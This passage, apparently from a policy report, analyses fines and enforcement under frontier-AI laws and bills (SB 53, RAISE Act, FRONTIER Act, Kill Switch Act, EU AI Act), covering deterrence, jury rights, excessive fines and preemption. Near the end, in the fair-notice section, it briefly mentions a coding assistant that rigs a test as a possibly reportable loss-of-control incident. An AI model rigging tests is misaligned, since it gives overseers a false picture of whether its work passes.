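| California SB 53 | Missing documents or incident reports, false statements, breaking the company's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general, by suing |
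| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general, by suing |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California, plus failing to get an audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general, by suing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Breaking reporting, audit or assessment duties | $1 million per violation per day | Federal or participating state attorney general, by suing |
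| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Operating without a current registration | $10,000 a day | Federal or participating state attorney general, by suing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Defying a stop order | $10 million per violation per day | Federal Attorney General, by suing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Most breaches | $2 million a day | Homeland Security, after offering a hearing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | Homeland Security, after offering a hearing |
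| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Refusing to take part in testing, or deploying without taking part | At least $1 million a day, with no maximum | Not stated |

The three state laws are close copies of one another. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the fine on the severity of the violation. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* also does this, but triples the maximum for repeat violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same maximums for first and repeat violations under the final Illinois law.

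Legislators in both California and New York started with much larger fines. An amendment cut New York's from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California legislators cut the fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

The fine for a missing disclosure statement is far smaller. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lets a state office levy $1,000 a day after a hearing, and an earlier version of the Illinois law, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, gave that state's agency the same power. A full year of these fines comes to $365,000, which is less than many AI engineers earn.

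### How the European Commission sets a fine

For providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, for withholding information, refusing access to a model, defying a Commission measure and breaking the underlying rules. If the maximum for refusing access were lower, a provider that expected a bad evaluation could save money by refusing access. Commentaries disagree about the maximum for withholding information from the Commission. Some may have confused it with the maximum in Article 99, which is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities.

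The European Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It first sends the provider its preliminary findings. Under the Commission's procedural regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

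A drafting flaw in Article 101 could matter in an emergency. The article lists what the Commission should consider when setting a "periodic penalty payment", a penalty that grows for as long as a company refuses to comply, but the sentence that grants the power to penalise mentions only fines. A provider could argue that the Commission therefore cannot charge it by the day. The Commission could make a new request and fine the provider for refusing that one too, but it would have to repeat the whole procedure. The EU's Digital Services Act expressly allows periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion.

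### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in 1968. Let q be the chance that the government catches and fines the developer, F the fine and G the gain from breaking the rule. A developer that cares only about money will obey when

q × F > G

Suppose a developer gains $20 million a day by defying a stop order for 45 days, for a total of $900 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum fine for one continuing violation would be $450 million, so the developer would keep $450 million even if it were certain to pay the fine. The Kill Switch Act's maximum would be $900 million, which equals the gain, so any chance of escaping the fine would make defiance profitable on average. If the chance of a fine were 50%, the daily maximum would have to exceed $40 million for defiance to lose money on average.

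The table shows how likely a fine must be for each maximum to deter a developer. The EU columns assume a single fine of €900 million (3% of a €30 billion turnover) and give the gain in euros.

| Gain per day | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act | EU, 45-day breach | EU, 180-day breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 million | 50% | 25% | 25% | Never |
| 20 million | Never | Never | Never | Never |

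Daily fines grow with the gain from a breach, so they deter a long breach as well as a short one. A single fine deters less the longer the breach lasts, so the doubt about periodic payments in Europe is serious.

The more visible a breach is, the more likely it is to be fined, so fines are weakest against forbidden internal use, which outsiders can hardly detect.

Delay weakens fines further. If the developer pays $450 million three years later and could have earned 10% a year on the money, the fine costs it only about $338 million in today's terms. Judges and agencies also often impose less than the maximum. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department must consider good faith and whether the company disclosed the violation itself. That gives companies a reason to report violations, but it also lowers the expected fine.

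However, the government might count several violations a day, for example if a developer both trained and used a banned model. A cloud company that knowingly helped would owe its own fine. Congress could deal with the shortfall more directly by setting the maximum fine at the daily amount or three times the developer's gain, whichever is higher. That would deter any breach that had more than a one-in-three chance of being fined, though officials would struggle to calculate the gain from internal research.

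### Flat fines and fines that grow with the company

For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the EU maximum is roughly 900 times California's flat $1 million. Suppose a developer's own safety framework requires a test that would delay a launch by a week, at a cost of $20 million a day. Skipping the test saves $140 million. California would have to prove 140 separate violations to take that gain away, and New York would have to prove 48. Neither state's penalty section defines a single violation, so a court might count each broken promise or each model, but it would probably not find that many violations in one skipped test.

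Turnover is a poor measure for some developers. The 3% figure exceeds €15 million only when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a start-up with no sales could spend $1 billion training a dangerous model and risk a fine of at most €15 million. For a developer inside a larger company, the maximum fine depends on whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, but in competition cases the Commission counts the whole corporate group's, and it would probably argue for the same approach here. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion if the whole group counted.

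The main fine in California's vetoed SB 1047 was up to 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing would have risked a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, even if it had no sales. But the bill reserved these fines for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

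A fine based on training cost would shrink while the danger stayed the same, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to train equally capable models. A law could set the maximum fine at a share of turnover or a share of training cost, whichever is higher. This would cover both a rich company with a cheap model and a start-up with an expensive one.

### What large fines have changed in Europe

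By late November 2026, no authority had announced a fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws. The best evidence on large fines therefore comes from European competition, platform and privacy cases.

In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give rivals the technical information they needed to make their software work with Windows. It later added €280.5 million, at €1.5 million for each day of non-compliance, and then another €899 million, which a court cut to €860 million. The Commission did not consider Microsoft compliant until October 2007. The fines probably helped to change Microsoft's conduct, but this took three and a half years, and AI developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time.

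Apple acted faster after the Commission fined it €500 million in April 2025 for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. It had 60 days to comply or face periodic payments, and it changed its terms in late June, just as the deadline expired. The fine was well under 1% of Apple's yearly revenue, so the prospect of further payments and a precise instruction probably mattered more than the amount.

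The largest privacy fine had less effect. In May 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States and ordered it to suspend the transfers. Before the deadline, the EU approved a new legal arrangement for such transfers, and Meta continued them.

Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search tool from photographs on the web, shows that fines may not make a company comply when it has little to lose in Europe. France fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it had complied. Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, then said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

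The leading American AI developers have European offices and customers, so they would probably behave more like Apple than Clearview. That makes the lack of daily penalties in Article 101 a bigger practical problem than its 3% cap on fines.

### When a company cannot pay

A fine can't take more than a company owns. If a model contributed to $100 billion in damage, a developer worth $20 billion would lose $20 billion, and its owners would have no financial reason to care about the rest. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A developer that is already risking bankruptcy to beat its competitors has even less reason to fear a fine.

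Regulators can avoid part of this problem by fining a developer for skipping a precaution, before any disaster happens. The fine multiplied by the chance of being caught then has to exceed only what the developer saved. If an evaluation costs $50 million and regulators catch one in four developers that skip it, any fine above $200 million is enough, and a large developer can pay that. But regulators have to discover the omission in time, so this approach depends on regular inspections.

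Criminal penalties can affect people whom a fine on the company might not. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully directs a violation of a stop order, or who commits one, would face up to ten years in prison. Executives would have to serve that sentence themselves, even though their company may reimburse them for many other losses.

A conviction could also cost the company more than the civil fine. The bill sets a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, but a general federal statute lets courts raise criminal fines to twice the offender's gain unless Congress expressly rules this out. The bill does not rule it out, so the maximum criminal fine in the 45-day example would be $1.8 billion, four times the civil maximum. Under Southern Union v. United States (2012), a jury would have to find the size of the gain beyond a reasonable doubt.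 The Kill Switch Act contains no criminal penalties.

Prosecutors may find wilfulness hard to prove in a large company, where an engineer may restart a model without knowing about the order, and without the executive who knows about it finding out. Congress could remove the need to prove wilfulness by making executives liable for violations they had the authority to prevent. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a supermarket chain president's conviction on that basis over rats in a warehouse, but his fine was only $250. Wilful defiance of a clear order is a much better basis for prison. Imprisoning AI executives under the Park rule would be too harsh, because they may not know how to prevent a failure, and it would encourage staff to hide problems.

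A judge can back an injunction with contempt fines high enough to outweigh the developer's gain, even if the statute's daily maximum is too low. But in United Mine Workers v. Bagwell (1994), the Supreme Court set aside $52 million in contempt fines against a union that had repeatedly violated a complex injunction during a strike. It held that the fines were criminal punishment, so the union should have had a jury trial. Fines imposed without a jury would be more likely to be upheld if the judge simply ordered the developer to shut down a named training run and fined it for each day it kept the run going.

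### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, could not impose fines for securities fraud in its in-house proceedings. The Court reasoned that fines meant to punish belong in the kind of court that traditionally used juries, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. It also relied on securities fraud's close resemblance to ordinary fraud, which juries have long decided.

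The Court reached a different result on 4 June 2026, by eight votes to one, in a case about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. The companies paid, then argued that they should have had a jury. The Court ruled against them because they had never had to pay. To collect from a company that refuses, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the case to a jury from the beginning. Meanwhile, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot hold it against the company.

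Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) derives from the ruling a general rule that an agency may decide on a fine without a jury if the duty to pay begins only after a fresh jury trial. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the jury analysis but dissented because the Court gave the companies no relief, although they had obeyed an order they "in good faith believed was obligatory".

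The Kill Switch Act does not fit that rule well. The U.S. House text lets Homeland Security assess the fine itself and provides no jury trial before the company must pay. General federal law lets agencies charge interest on unpaid fines and deduct them from other federal payments, such as money due under a government contract. A Kill Switch fine would therefore look much more like the securities fines that the Court rejected in Jarkesy.

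The government's best defence of fines imposed without a jury is Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (1977). The Court let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury because Congress had created new duties unknown to the common law. Jarkesy narrowed that decision but did not overrule it. A duty to build a shutdown mechanism is new in the same way. But a company fined for letting a dangerous system keep running would reply that the claim resembles negligence or nuisance, which are centuries old. That argument is strong enough that Congress should not assume courts would uphold such fines without a jury.

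Congress could copy the FCC's procedure or let a company move its case to a federal court. Either option would delay the fine and could make the department depend on Justice Department lawyers who have other priorities. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could avoid that dependence by letting an agency bring its own suits.

The FRONTIER Act is much safer because the government would have to sue for every fine. Under Tull v. United States (1987), a water pollution case, the jury would decide whether the developer broke the law and the judge would set the amount. But in a suit over a final stop order, the bill would bar the court from reconsidering whether the order was valid, so the jury would decide whether the developer disobeyed it, not whether the model was dangerous.

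Courts would probably uphold that restriction. In Yakus v. United States (1944), the Supreme Court upheld convictions for breaking wartime price limits, even though the trial court could not consider whether the limits were valid, because sellers could have challenged them elsewhere. A developer could likewise challenge a final order by bringing its own suit.

The jury problem applies only to monetary penalties. An order to stop a model resembles an injunction, which judges traditionally decide without a jury. The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind the states, so Jarkesy does not prevent New York's office from levying its small daily fines.

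### When a fine is excessive

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and Timbs v. Indiana (2019) confirmed that this limit applies to the states. In United States v. Bajakajian (1998), the government tried to keep $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare when leaving the country. The Supreme Court held that taking the full amount would be grossly disproportionate because the money was lawful and the failure to report it had caused little harm. The Court has never decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies.

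A fine of $450 million for defying an order meant to prevent mass deaths would probably survive a constitutional challenge, especially if the developer gained twice that amount by defying it. The FRONTIER Act's fines for paperwork violations are easier to challenge. A developer that published its safety framework 100 days late could owe $100 million, even if nobody was in danger. But the Act's $1 million a day is a maximum, so a judge could avoid the constitutional problem by setting a smaller fine.

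The U.S. Senate text of the Risk Evaluation Act sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, whatever the size of the developer or the seriousness of the breach. A small developer that handed over a file 90 days late would owe at least $90 million. Congress could fix this by turning the minimum into a maximum and listing factors for the judge to weigh, as the Kill Switch Act does for the department.

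Courts also have to decide whether to judge each day's fine or the total. A Colorado motel went without workers' compensation insurance until its daily fines reached $841,200. In Colorado Department of Labor v. Dami Hospitality (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies, but told judges to assess each day's fine separately. Federal courts don't have to follow that ruling. If they did, it would favour the government, because a $10 million fine for one day of defiance is easier to justify than a $450 million total.

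A company's wealth can also affect the size of a fine. In People v. Johnson & Johnson (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in fines for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, less than half a percent of the company's net worth. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations and fined the company $1,250 for each. The state relied partly on the Unfair Competition Law, which it is now using against OpenAI. California could therefore win a much larger fine under that law than under SB 53 if it can show that misleading safety claims reached many customers.

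### Fair notice of what the law forbids

The government may not fine a company under a rule too vague to follow. In FCC v. Fox (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against two television networks over brief nudity and swearing, because the FCC had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts.

The vaguest standard in the FRONTIER Act is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not impose a fine for misjudging that balance, which would be hard to defend. The bill does fine the largest developers for violations such as failing to hire a verifier, refusing access or missing a deadline. A developer could receive a report that its safeguards are inadequate, respond on time with a weak plan and owe no fine, unless it had also broken its own safety framework. The Secretary also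 could not issue a stop order unless the danger was imminent.

This is the largest gap in the bill's fines. Congress could close it without creating a notice problem by letting the Under Secretary for AI Security order a developer to make a specific repair by a specific date, and fine the developer if it missed the date. Stop orders already set such a timetable.

The Kill Switch Act defines loss of control so broadly that a company might not realise it must report an incident in which a coding assistant rigs a test, yet it could be fined up to $2 million for each day it fails to do so. Published examples of what to report would make such fines fairer and easier to collect.

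When a state fines a developer for breaking its own safety framework, the developer can hardly claim to be surprised by a rule it wrote, but it can still dispute what the rule means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the model did not need the safeguards. A developer that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to write vague commitments. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

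### What federal law would do to state fines

Congress can override, or "preempt", state law. The FRONTIER Act's ban on new state obligations would probably end most of the fines in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, because those fines punish failures in the areas the Act covers. A state could argue that duties already in force are not "new", but the sponsors clearly meant the ban to include existing duties.

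In return, state attorneys general who opt in could sue under the federal law, where a report 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million under California law. But if the federal government sued first, states could not sue the same developer over the same violations while that case was pending. If it sued second, the state's case would pause and resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. A lenient federal settlement could therefore end a strong state case.

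The bill's timing would also leave a gap in enforcement. The preemption clause has no start date, so it would apply at once, but large developers would have up to a year to adopt and follow a federal safety framework. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could no longer fine a developer for ignoring its framework, and the federal government could not do so until March 2028. The Commerce Department would also have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

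Supporters want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Their position is reasonable because developers usually release the same model in every state, and filing different reports about it in each would add cost without adding much safety. But the three state laws so far impose nearly identical duties, so the rules don't yet vary much between states.

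The earlier Illinois text would let a developer comply with Illinois law by meeting an equivalent federal standard, and would treat a breach of that standard as a breach of Illinois law. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, and the state could still sue if federal officials did nothing.

Critics of preemption worry that it would replace working laws with weaker protection. In June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The preemption clause in the July bill has no end date. The more serious objection is that the Attorney General, who would enforce the federal rules, serves the president, and an administration that wanted to protect a favoured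 developer could sue first and settle for little.

Trahan's November outline would keep state laws that are more protective. If she turns it into a bill, the text should specify whether a higher state fine for breaking the same duty counts as more protective. Congress has been slow with AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September. New York and Illinois will be able to seek their first fines from 1 January 2027 unless Congress acts before then.
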